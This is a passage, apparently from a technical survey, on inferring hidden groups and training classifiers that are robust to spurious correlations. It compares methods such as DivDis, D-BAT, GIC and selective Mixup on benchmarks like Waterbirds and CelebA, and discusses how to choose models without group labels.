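| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
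| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, including the text task MultiNLI. But ERM and group DRO had neither minority examples nor unlabelled data to learn from, so Lee and colleagues call these baselines naive.

They also compared DivDis with two methods that receive labelled examples from the target data. One adds labelled minority examples to the training set and runs ERM. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains an ERM model and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128 labels. However, only DivDis also used the unlabelled validation images, which gave it an advantage. The result shows that a user who has plenty of unlabelled data but can label only a few examples can do well by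 training the heads first and then using the labels to choose between them.

Training the models to disagree is essential. Two independently trained networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC, and choosing between them with the same labels raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background.

On the ordinary versions of the benchmarks, where the training data contain some minority examples, DivDis has less of an advantage. With each method's settings chosen using group labels, DivDis reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. The weak result on CelebA may be due to its validation set, which has almost the same group mix as the training set and so does little to make the heads disagree.

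Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a spurious correlation that occurs naturally. In a large set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. They measured how well each model ranks X-rays with a collapsed lung above those without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For patients without a drain, the score rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis. The gain was small and required some knowledge of which patients had a drain, because the unlabelled sample had equal numbers of X-rays with and without one.

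### How the spurious ratio affects each loss

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on the comparison data's spurious ratio. D-BAT trains its models one after the other, so they also built a sequential version of DivDis that differed from D-BAT only in its loss.

Benoit and colleagues begin with points on a square, where the true rule assigns points in the right half to class 1. The training data contain only points from the top-left and bottom-right quarters, so a second rule, which assigns points in the bottom half to class 1, also fits them perfectly. The researchers treat this second rule as spurious and assume that the first model learns it. The second model's decision boundary must be a straight line through the centre, and which line it learns depends on the comparison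 data.

| Spurious ratio of the comparison data | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the top-right and bottom-left quarters) | The true rule | A diagonal line |
| 0.5 (all four quarters equally) | The opposite of the spurious rule | The true rule |

At a ratio of 0, the true and spurious rules disagree about every comparison point, which is what D-BAT's penalty encourages. DivDis instead favours predictions that match the first model's on half of the points. The diagonal line does this by cutting both quarters in half, so it would classify only 75% of the points on the full square correctly.

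At a ratio of 0.5, the true rule agrees with the spurious one on half of the points and is independent of it, so DivDis finds the true rule. D-BAT's penalty keeps falling until the second model disagrees with the first everywhere, including in the two quarters that contain the training data. The second model therefore mislabels the training data.

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with images that place a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a photograph of a car or truck. In the training data, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the vehicle is the true label. D-BAT was most accurate when the unlabelled data had a spurious ratio of 0, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at a ratio of 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Choosing the best α for each ratio did not eliminate this drop.

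As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance, because the digit and the vehicle then carried the same information in the unlabelled data too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related result for methods that learn from several labelled environments. If the spurious feature behaves the same way in all of them, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features.

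The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA where hair colour is the label and gender predicts it perfectly in the training data. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at the ratio that suits its loss. But between 0 and 0.5, the differences in average accuracy were less than two points, and DivDis matched D-BAT even at 0. On this dataset, having unlabelled data that broke the correlation mattered much more than using the ideal ratio for the loss. Benoit and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy for this test, and it may have changed more than the average.

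### Which loss suits the running example

The comparison data in the running example have a spurious ratio of 0.6. The attribute and the core feature match in 600 examples and differ in 400. Their mutual information there is

0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 nats,

compared with 0.368 in the training data and a maximum of 0.693. The two features are therefore almost independent, as DivDis requires, but disagree on only 40% of the examples. This favours DivDis.

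Suppose that the first head has learned the core feature and predicts it with certainty. If the second head also learned the core feature, the mutual information between the heads would be 0.693. With λ₁ = 10, which Lee and colleagues used in most of their experiments, this would add 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 to the loss. A calibrated second head that learned the attribute instead outputs 0.9 or 0.1, which lowers the mutual information to 0.013. It adds 0.325 in cross-entropy and 0.13 in weighted mutual information, or about 0.45 in total. If the second head can respond to the two features in any combination, the one with the lowest loss follows the attribute for every λ₁ above about 0.36.

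With D-BAT, the result depends on α. The second model lowers its cross-entropy by predicting the correct label in the training data, but lowers its penalty by predicting the wrong label in the comparison data. Examples with the usual pairing of label and attribute make up 90% of the training data and 60% of the comparison data. If both datasets have equal weight, the second model's best probability for their correct label is

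0.9/(0.9 + 0.6 α).

For the minority examples, the value is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4α). The second model follows the attribute if the first value is above one half and this one is below, which requires α to be between 0.25 and 1.5. If α is smaller, the model learns the core feature again, and if α is larger, it predicts the wrong label for every example.

These limits arise because, when the first model already predicts every label, D-BAT's second model is effectively a dataset classifier. It outputs the label for examples that look like training data and the opposite label for those that look like comparison data. The weight α sets the cutoff at r = 1/α, where r is again the ratio of comparison density to training density. The cutoff separates the groups only if it falls between the majority's ratio of 2/3 and the minority's ratio of 4.

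If the first model had learned the attribute instead, D-BAT's second model would find the core feature for any α below 1.5. So D-BAT can work here, but a user who doesn't know the group mix can't calculate which α values will work. Benoit and colleagues used α = 5 for their main digit-and-vehicle experiments, which would be too high for this example.

### The network and the number of models

The loss and the data do not fully determine what the second model learns. Benoit and colleagues prove that for a set of n unlabelled examples, there can be 2n − 1 labellings such that any two disagree on at least half of the examples and none is right on more than half. With 1,000 comparison examples, one could in principle train 1,999 models that satisfy the disagreement condition without finding one that is right more than half of the time. In practice, the methods do better because networks learn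 some features more readily than others, so the choice of network matters.

To measure this, Benoit and colleagues tested both methods on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a collection of images of household objects in several visual styles, using ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows four of these combinations, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and MoCo-v2 is a method for pretraining without labels.

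| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC: DivDis | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, with labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

The best network for one dataset was not the best for the other, and the second-best option scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. On Office-Home, plain ERM with the transformer reached 75.9%. D-BAT scored about three points higher than ERM, and DivDis scored lower. DivDis's best result on Waterbirds-CC, 70.5%, is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues report. Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and switched off data augmentation, which may explain the gap.

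The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built training data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so that two spurious rules both matched the true label. A simple fully connected network learned the first rule most readily, and a convolutional network learned the second. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled data. In one set, the first rule had a spurious ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of 0.5, and the fully connected network scored 89.2% and the convolutional network 56.7%. In the other set, the ratios were swapped, and the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Each network did well only when the unlabelled data contradicted the rule it learned most readily.

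Training more than two models did not make up for a poor choice of network. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis using the second-best network scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth models were all worse than the second. DivDis's accuracy dropped with 64 heads, possibly because the loss averages over all pairs of heads and becomes harder to minimize.

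More heads can help when there are more features to find. Lee and colleagues tested images made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number block from 66.5% to 75.1%. But accuracy on the hardest block, which showed photographs, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, so no head had really learned it.

### Attempts to reduce the sensitivity

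Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the comparison data's spurious ratio and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a ratio that suits the loss. Both are difficult when the spurious attribute is unknown. If an ERM model relies on that attribute, its accuracy on a small labelled sample of the comparison data gives a rough estimate of the ratio. In the running example, 100 labels would give an estimate of 0.6, plus or minus about 0.05, which is precise enough to prefer DivDis.

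Another option is to let the models disagree on only part of the unlabelled data, as *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) does for complete correlations. This fits the running example better than D-BAT's penalty, because the attribute and core feature should disagree on 400 comparison examples and agree on the other 600.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to work without a separate unlabelled dataset. The adapted method no longer depends on that dataset's spurious ratio, but it also lacks the information that a different group mix provides. If used to find hidden groups, it would therefore face the limit that Lin and colleagues proved for methods that use a single pool of inputs and labels.

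## Checking the groups and choosing settings

GIC and the disagreement methods assign every training example to a group even when they have not found the spurious attribute. Benchmarks with known groups show which mistakes to expect, but on a new dataset a user has to judge the groups and choose the settings with few or no group labels.

### Precision and recall

For a minority group, *recall* is the share of its true members that a method assigns to it, and *precision* is the share of the examples assigned to it that belong there. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either. In class 1 of the running example, a method that assigned all 500 training examples to the majority would be 90% accurate but find no minority examples.

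An attribute classifier that is right about 90% of the examples in each group has a recall of 90% there but a precision of only 50%, like the earlier cut on the dataset classifier's scores. The rarer the group, the more the false positives swamp it:

| Class | Minority | Majority | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 of the running example | 50 | 450 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
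| Blond people in CelebA | 1,387 | 22,880 | 1,248 | 2,288 | 35% |
| Waterbirds in Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 50 | 106 | 32% |

To reach 80% precision on CelebA at the same recall, the classifier would have to recognize 98.6% of the blond women as women.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, apply the same arithmetic to an ERM model's errors. If the model's predictions match the spurious attribute with probability 1 − ε, and the attribute matches the label with probability ρ, the minority's share of the errors is

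(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For Waterbirds they use ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, which gives 72%. That figure is optimistic for JTT, because about half of its error set came from a single majority group. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 32%.

Han and Zou measured precision and recall for the groups that GIC inferred on their four benchmarks. Recall was above 60% on all four, and above 80% on coloured MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. GIC had clearly higher recall than ERM and EIIL's inference stage, and higher precision on almost all the datasets.

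Waterbirds, where recall was lowest, has two minority groups of very different sizes, and Han and Zou do not specify how they combined them when computing recall. A method that found 90% of the 184 landbirds on water and none of the 56 waterbirds on land would have a recall of 69% if the groups were pooled, but 45% if the two groups' recalls were averaged. Reporting recall separately for each group is safer.

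A method can trade recall for precision by flagging only the examples it is surest about. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) tests this trade-off with GERNE, a method that trains on two kinds of batches with different strengths of spurious correlation and extrapolates from the difference between their gradients. When the attribute is unknown, GERNE treats the examples on which an ERM model is least confident as the minority. On a version of coloured MNIST with 249 minority images out of 55,000, flagging about 28 images gave perfect precision but found less than a fifth of the minority. The final model still reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 35% for ERM. When GERNE flagged 1% of the images, fewer than 40% of those were minority images, and it needed stronger extrapolation to compensate. Asaad and colleagues tuned the extrapolation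 on the test set, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic. They conclude that the best results require both high precision and high recall.

### What GIC gets wrong

Han and Zou also looked at the images whose attribute GIC misclassified. On CelebA, 91.7% of the errors they show are women classified as men, most of them with short hair or with headgear that hides their hair. The other 8.3% are men classified as women, mostly men with long hair. On Waterbirds, 71.3% are water scenes classified as land, typically with branches, greenery or reflections of trees. The other 28.7% are land scenes with large blue areas, classified as water.

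These percentages depend on how common each kind of image is. Blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1 in CelebA's training set, so if the errors come from the blond class, GIC misclassified a larger share of the men than of the women. In Waterbirds, land backgrounds are almost three times as common as water backgrounds. If the errors come from the training set, GIC misclassified water backgrounds at about seven times the rate of land backgrounds. Mistaking water for land lowers recall among landbirds, because GIC misses landbirds on water. It also lowers precision among waterbirds, because GIC wrongly adds waterbirds on water to the inferred minority.

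Han and Zou call this pattern "semantic consistency." GIC groups images that look alike, even if people would label them differently. They acknowledge that this harms methods that resample the groups, because the inferred group of blond men contains many blond women. In the CelebA row of the table above, making the two inferred blond groups equal in size would raise the true share of men among blond people from 6% to only 18%, not the intended 50%.

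But the GIC paper argues that the same grouping errors help Mixup. One of Mixup's strategies blends images with the same label but different attributes, such as a blond woman and a blond man, to weaken the link between blond hair and looking like a woman. If the man has long hair, the blended image keeps a feature that the network may associate with women. A short-haired woman whom GIC has labelled as a man might therefore be a better image to blend in.

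This is plausible if the network relies on hair length rather than gender, but the evidence is thin. GIC's groups gave a higher worst-group accuracy than the true groups only on CelebA, and the 0.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs. A direct test would use the true groups but choose only short-haired men as partners.

### Setting γ and the training length

GIC's two main settings are the KL term's weight γ and the number of epochs K used to train the attribute classifier. Han and Zou choose both by checking that the loss's KL term rises and its cross-entropy term falls during training.

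1. Start with γ = 10 and K = 20, and plot both terms by epoch.
2. If the KL term falls while the cross-entropy rises, reduce K to 15, then 14, and so on down to 1.
3. If reducing K isn't enough, lower γ to 5, then 4, 3, 2 and 1, adjusting K each time.
4. Stop once the KL term no longer falls while the cross-entropy rises.

On Waterbirds with unlabelled comparison data, the cross-entropy began to rise at around epoch 10, so they set K to 10.

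The procedure needs no group labels, but it checks only whether training is going smoothly, not whether the classifier has found the attribute. In the running example with labelled comparison data, the attribute has a lower loss than the core feature only if γ is above 1.44. If the search went down to γ = 1, the classifier would switch from the attribute to the core feature, and both terms would fall to zero. Step 2 wouldn't catch this because it checks for a rising cross-entropy, so a simultaneous fall in both terms is also a warning sign.

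With unlabelled comparison data, the curves are even less informative. In the running example, the core feature has a lower cross-entropy than the attribute and the same KL term, so a classifier that learned the core feature would produce ideal curves. But if the number of inferred minority examples is close to zero, the classifier has probably learned to predict the label itself.

### Where group labels return

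Han and Zou use the validation set's group labels for *early stopping*, which means keeping the final model from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on that set. They also report results without this rule. The table shows worst-group accuracy with Mixup.

| Dataset | Labelled comparison data: with the rule | Without | Unlabelled comparison data: with the rule | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
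| Coloured MNIST | 72.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 63.1% |
| Waterbirds | 86.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 80.5% |
| CelebA | 89.4% | 86.9% | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| CivilComments | 72.5% | 67.6% | 72.3% | 66.6% |

The losses range from 2.5 to 8.6 points. The largest loss with any training method was 11.2 points, on Waterbirds, when Han and Zou repeated the inferred minority examples and the comparison data had no labels. Early stopping also affects the trade-off between kinds of accuracy. On Waterbirds with labelled comparison data, Mixup's average accuracy was three points higher without the early-stopping rule.

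Even the lower figures may depend indirectly on group labels. For the runs that repeat minority examples, Han and Zou took their other settings from JTT, and Liu and colleagues had tuned those settings using known validation groups.

Group labels are commonly used to choose the final version of a method. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this for all of the many methods it compares, including some that need no group labels for training. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a user without group labels should expect lower accuracy than the published figures.

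### Selecting a model without group labels

If the validation data have class labels, one can choose the model with the highest *worst-class accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Asaad and colleagues compared this rule with choosing by worst-group accuracy. The table shows GERNE's worst-group test accuracy under each rule.

| Dataset | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by worst-class accuracy |
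|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 86.3% | 74.2% |
| CivilComments | 71.0% | 63.1% |

On CivilComments, the second figure is no better than ERM's 63.2%. Like GERNE, Deep Feature Reweighting dropped on CelebA, from 86.3% to 73.7%, but it stayed at 89.0% on Waterbirds.

Asaad and colleagues attribute the difference to the validation sets. The Waterbirds set is balanced within each class, so a model that fails on one background loses a lot of class accuracy. The CelebA set has so few blond men that a model can fail on them and still do well on the blond class.

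In class 1 of the running example, the group mix can change which model we choose. Suppose model A correctly classifies 95% of the majority group and 50% of the minority group, while model B correctly classifies 85% and 80%.

| Data used for selection | Minority share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data with the training mix | 10% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| Comparison data | 40% | 77% | 83% |

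Using the comparison data, we would choose the right model, B, but we would choose the wrong one using held-out training data. For these two models, the choice switches when the minority makes up 25% of the class. Labelled comparison data can therefore help with model selection as well as group inference, if the minority is common enough in them.

Average accuracy has the same limitation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents POTER, a method that reweights training data using a reference set. POTER reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when true group labels were used to build the reference set and choose the model. It reached 89.3% without group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and average validation accuracy to choose the model. According to the paper, the drop is small because the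 validation set represents the test data. CelebA would probably be harder.

Another option is to use inferred groups for the validation data too. Garg and colleagues' method builds a tree of classifiers that sends correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch. To decide how deep to make the tree, Garg and colleagues sort the validation examples by predicted branch and take the lowest accuracy among the branches. They report that this figure closely follows the true worst-group accuracy. A deeper tree remains acceptable if its figure p is no more than

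1.96 √(p\*(1 − p\*)/n)

below the best so far, p\*, where n is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. At 85% accuracy and 133 examples, the margin is 6 points, so smaller differences don't affect the decision.

A GIC user could similarly apply the attribute classifier to labelled validation data and choose the final model by its accuracy on the worst inferred group. The groups need not be very precise. For example, if the inferred group of blond men in CelebA's validation set contained 164 men and 144 women, as in the earlier example on readjusting the comparison data, the accuracies above would give model A a score of 71% on this group and model B 82%. A's score is far too high, since it gets only half of the men right, but the two models are still ranked correctly. This approach would fail if GIC had found the wrong attribute, because the user would then choose a model for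 its accuracy on irrelevant groups.

Even true group labels don't help much if the minority is tiny. Delzer and Bender selected models by their average accuracy across groups, with as few as two validation examples in a minority group. They warn that a long search may find a model that gets both examples right by chance. A model with 50% accuracy on the group will get both right a quarter of the time, so if 20 such models have independent results, at least one will almost certainly do so.

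### Checks on a new dataset

The simplest check is to repeat group inference with new random seeds and compare the inferred minorities. If they hardly overlap, the groups are not stable enough to use. If they do overlap, keeping only the examples flagged in both runs may raise precision. In the running example, suppose two runs each have 90% recall and flag 10% of the majority, with independent errors. Both runs would then flag the same 40 or so minority examples and 5 majority examples from class 1, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 81%. But GIC's errors on short-haired women have a common cause, so runs with new seeds would probably repeat them. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the groups are right.

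A *null test* shows what the method finds when the comparison data carry no information. It splits the training set randomly into two halves and runs the full procedure with one half as comparison data, so the group mixes differ only by chance. Han and Zou explain that GIC then reduces to inferring groups with ERM.

In the running example, chance differences between two halves of 500 would give the attribute a KL term of about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.226 for the real comparison data. A trained classifier could produce a higher null value, because it searches many features for one that differs and because MINE's estimates are noisy, so it is best to repeat the whole procedure on several random splits, using the same dataset sizes as the real run. If the real KL term lies within the range of the null values, there is no evidence that the comparison data helped. If the inferred groups are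 also the same in the real and null runs, they probably come from the training data alone. In CelebA, where the true attribute's KL term is only 0.0002, the null test would probably give this result even though GIC's groups are useful.

The feature network can distort the test. If it was trained on the training images, as it was for Waterbirds, it may represent them differently from new images. This effect is present in both halves of the null test but not in the real comparison data. Using a network trained on neither dataset avoids the problem.

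Another check is to plant an attribute in the data and see whether the method finds it. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) planted two artifacts, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, in chest X-rays. Their clustering method, which uses an image model's features and the classifier's predictions, produced separate subgroups for all four combinations of the artifacts. To reproduce the running example for GIC, one could tag 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0 in the training data, and 60% and 40%, respectively, in the comparison data. If GIC didn't find the tag, that would suggest a problem with the features or settings. Finding it would be weaker evidence that GIC works, because a planted tag can be easier to detect than a natural attribute.

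If the data include other recorded information, it can help to explain the groups. On real X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues compared each of their 15 subgroups with the rest of the data on attributes such as sex, age and the direction of the X-ray beam. They corrected for the number of tests and kept only differences that were also reasonably large. Their threshold is a Cohen's h of 0.3, where

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

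for an attribute with shares p₁ and p₂ in the two sets. A rise from 10% to 21% would just pass. Without such a threshold, almost any difference in a dataset of this size would count as significant. The direction of the beam and other features of how the image was taken explained the subgroups best. Some subgroups matched nothing on record.

Looking at the images can reveal information missing from the records. Bissoto and colleagues inspected one of the worst-performing subgroups and noticed that many of its patients had pacemakers. Separate pacemaker annotations for 200 of the test images supported this. They used these annotations only for the final evaluation, not for training or model selection, which is a good use for a small number of labels.

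To inspect the groups, it is best to compare random examples from the inferred minority with random examples from the majority *of the same class*. Otherwise the most obvious difference will be the class itself.

A few hand labels are enough to estimate precision. Labelling 100 randomly chosen members of an inferred minority gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed examples are mixed into the much larger inferred majority. In class 1 of the running example, the attribute classifier above assigns 410 examples to the majority, 5 of which belong to the minority. A random sample of 100 from those 410 would contain about one of the 5. Finding one would give a 95% range for recall from about two thirds to almost 100%.

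### Describing the difference in words

Some tools compare two sets of images and describe how they differ, which can help to name an attribute that nobody had thought of. This task is called *set difference captioning*. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, define a correct description as one that is "more true" for one set than for the other. They build on VisDiff, by Dunlap and colleagues, which works in two stages:

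- A *proposer* draws a small sample from each set. An image model writes a caption for every sampled image, and a language model reads the captions and suggests differences.
- A *ranker* checks each suggestion against all the images. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to find the suggestions that fit one set better than the other.

The second stage is necessary because the proposer is given so few images. For example, *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts VisDiff to radiology, samples 20 images from each set. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) changes the first stage by giving the language model a structured description of each set rather than captions of single images. Its descriptions of the differences were better than VisDiff's in five of six comparisons on the PairedImageSets benchmark.

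Benchmark scores may not carry over to hidden groups, because the benchmarks mostly use clean sets in which nearly every image fits the set's description. Lowering the *purity* of the sets in VisDiff's own benchmark makes them noisier. At a purity of 1 the sets are unchanged, and at 0 half of the images in each set are swapped with the other, so the sets no longer differ. Truetsch and colleagues add tests for sparse differences, where the description applies to only a few images even in the set where it is more common, such as when pink cars come into fashion but most cars are still other colours.

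Training and comparison data usually differ in this sparse way. If the minority makes up 10% of a class in the training data and 20% in the comparison data, 20-image samples of that class would contain about two and four minority images, respectively. A quarter of the time, the comparison sample would contain no more minority images than the training sample. With shares of 10% and 40%, this happens less than 2% of the time.

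The difference is larger between the inferred groups than between the datasets. In the running example, half of class 1's inferred minority has attribute 0, compared with about 1% of its inferred majority. This 49-percentage-point gap should be easier to describe than the 30-point gap between the datasets.

How the images are cropped also matters. Truetsch and colleagues crop each image to one road user and some of its surroundings, so that the descriptions don't mix up several objects. For bird photographs, a close crop could remove the background that a user is trying to identify.

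A description is only a hypothesis, because two sets can differ in ways the classifier ignores. For the inferred groups in CelebA, a tool might well suggest "short hair" rather than "men". One way to test this is to label hair length in a sample of blond women and check whether an ordinary classifier makes more mistakes on those with short hair.

Once an attribute has a name, CLIP can help find more examples of it. Truetsch and colleagues built part of their benchmark by retrieving the 100 images that best matched each keyword, and discarded sets with too many wrong matches. A user could search the validation data in the same way for waterbirds on land, but would need to check the matches by eye before adding them to a small labelled set for model selection.

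## Training a robust model on the inferred groups

Han and Zou used GIC's groups with four training methods: group DRO, subsampling, upsampling and a selective form of Mixup. Examples assigned to the wrong group affect these methods differently. In the published results, the choice of training method matters about as much as the choice of group inference method.

### Four training methods and their response to errors

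The attribute classifier from the previous section, which correctly labels 90% of the examples in each group, shows how the methods differ. In class 1 of the running example, its inferred minority contains 45 minority and 45 majority examples, and its inferred majority contains 5 minority and 405 majority examples.

*Group DRO* gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has a high loss. Suppose that the model misclassifies 40% of the true minority and 5% of the true majority, and that half of the examples in the inferred minority actually belong to the majority. The inferred minority's error rate is then only 22.5%, well below the true minority's, and half of the extra weight that Group DRO gives the inferred group goes to majority examples.

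*Subsampling* keeps every example in the smallest inferred group and draws the same number from each of the others. With the true groups, this would leave 50 examples per group, and the minority would make up half of each class. With the inferred groups, it leaves 90 per group, and class 1 contains about 46 minority examples out of 180, or 26%. Subsampling also discards a lot of data. On Waterbirds, subsampling with the true groups would keep only 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images.

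*Upsampling*, JTT's second step, keeps all the data and repeats the inferred minority examples. If each appears nine times, class 1 has 45 × 9 + 5 = 410 minority examples and 45 × 9 + 405 = 810 majority examples, so the minority's share is 34%. It would be 50% with the true groups. More repetition raises the share toward a limit equal to the precision of the inferred minority, which is 50% here. The limit would be 30% if the precision were 30%.

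*Selective Mixup* comes from LISA, a method by Yao and colleagues. It blends two training examples into a new one,

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with label ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. LISA chooses the pairs in two ways. Some pairs have the same label but different attributes, like the blond woman and blond man in the previous section. Other pairs have the same attribute but different labels, such as a landbird and a waterbird that are both on water. Only the birds can then explain the difference in label.

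With the inferred groups above, about half of the pairs of each kind are wrong. A wrong same-label pair usually consists of two majority examples, such as two waterbirds on water. Their blend has the correct label and the usual background, so it does no more harm than an ordinary majority image. A wrong same-attribute pair does more harm because it usually combines a landbird on land with a waterbird on water. The background and the label then change together, so the blend preserves the spurious correlation.

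The kind of blending depends on the dataset. Han and Zou averaged whole images on coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, pasted a patch of one face into another on CelebA, and blended the network's internal representations of comments on CivilComments.

### The 2024 results

Selective Mixup gave the best results with GIC's groups. The table shows its worst-group accuracy with labelled comparison data, alongside that of the other methods in Han and Zou's main results. CnC uses an ERM model's predictions to find images of the same class that seem to differ in the attribute, then trains a second network to give them similar features. The last row is LISA, which uses the true groups.

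| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| EIIL | 65.5% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| CnC | not reported | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| GIC with Mixup | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| Mixup with true groups | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

GIC did much better than ERM and came within three points of Mixup with true groups on every dataset. All the methods in the table except ERM used validation group labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

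In Han and Zou's table, CnC's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 2.2 points higher than that of GIC with Mixup, although they write that GIC with Mixup does better on all four datasets than methods that train without group information. On CelebA, GIC led CnC by 0.6 points, less than CnC's reported variation of 0.9. GIC's lead is clearest on CivilComments. On coloured MNIST, it beat JTT by 4.9 points, but JTT's results varied by 5.1.

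The Waterbirds comparison also depends on which figures one uses for the older methods. Liu and colleagues originally reported 86.7% for JTT, slightly above GIC's result.

While worst-group accuracy rose, average accuracy fell from 97.3% with ERM to 89.6% with GIC and Mixup on Waterbirds, and from 94.9% to 91.9% on CelebA.

### How much better groups add

In the main results, the inferred groups and the training method change together. To separate their effects, Han and Zou also trained all four methods on groups from an ERM model and from EIIL's inference stage. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

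| Dataset and training method | ERM groups | EIIL groups | GIC, labelled data | GIC, unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Waterbirds, subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Waterbirds, upsampling | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| Waterbirds, Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
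| CelebA, subsampling | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 83.1% |
| CelebA, upsampling | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| CelebA, Mixup | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.5% |

With labelled comparison data, GIC's groups gave better results than both alternatives in all eight rows. The lead over the better alternative ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points and averaged 2.0. With unlabelled data, GIC fell behind in three rows: group DRO on CelebA, and upsampling and Mixup on Waterbirds.

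The labelled version's average lead was 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 2.7 on CelebA. If comparing the datasets caused these gains, they should be larger on Waterbirds, where the minority's share among waterbirds rises from 5% to 50%, than on CelebA, where the two datasets have almost the same group mix. Some of the gain on CelebA must therefore have another source, such as GIC's use of a small classifier on pretrained features.

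The training method also had a large effect. With GIC's groups, switching from group DRO to Mixup added 6.1 points on Waterbirds and 7.3 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, Mixup with groups from a plain ERM model beat group DRO with GIC's groups.

Group DRO also lost the most from imperfect groups. With true groups, it scored 89.9% on Waterbirds, almost ten points more than with GIC's groups. For Mixup, the difference was only 2.9 points. On CelebA, using the true groups raised group DRO's score by about five points but did not improve Mixup's. Group DRO's losses fit the earlier arithmetic. Mixup's smaller losses are harder to explain, since a wrong same-attribute pair preserves the spurious correlation. Han and Zou suggest that GIC's semantic consistency, discussed in the previous section, may be the reason.

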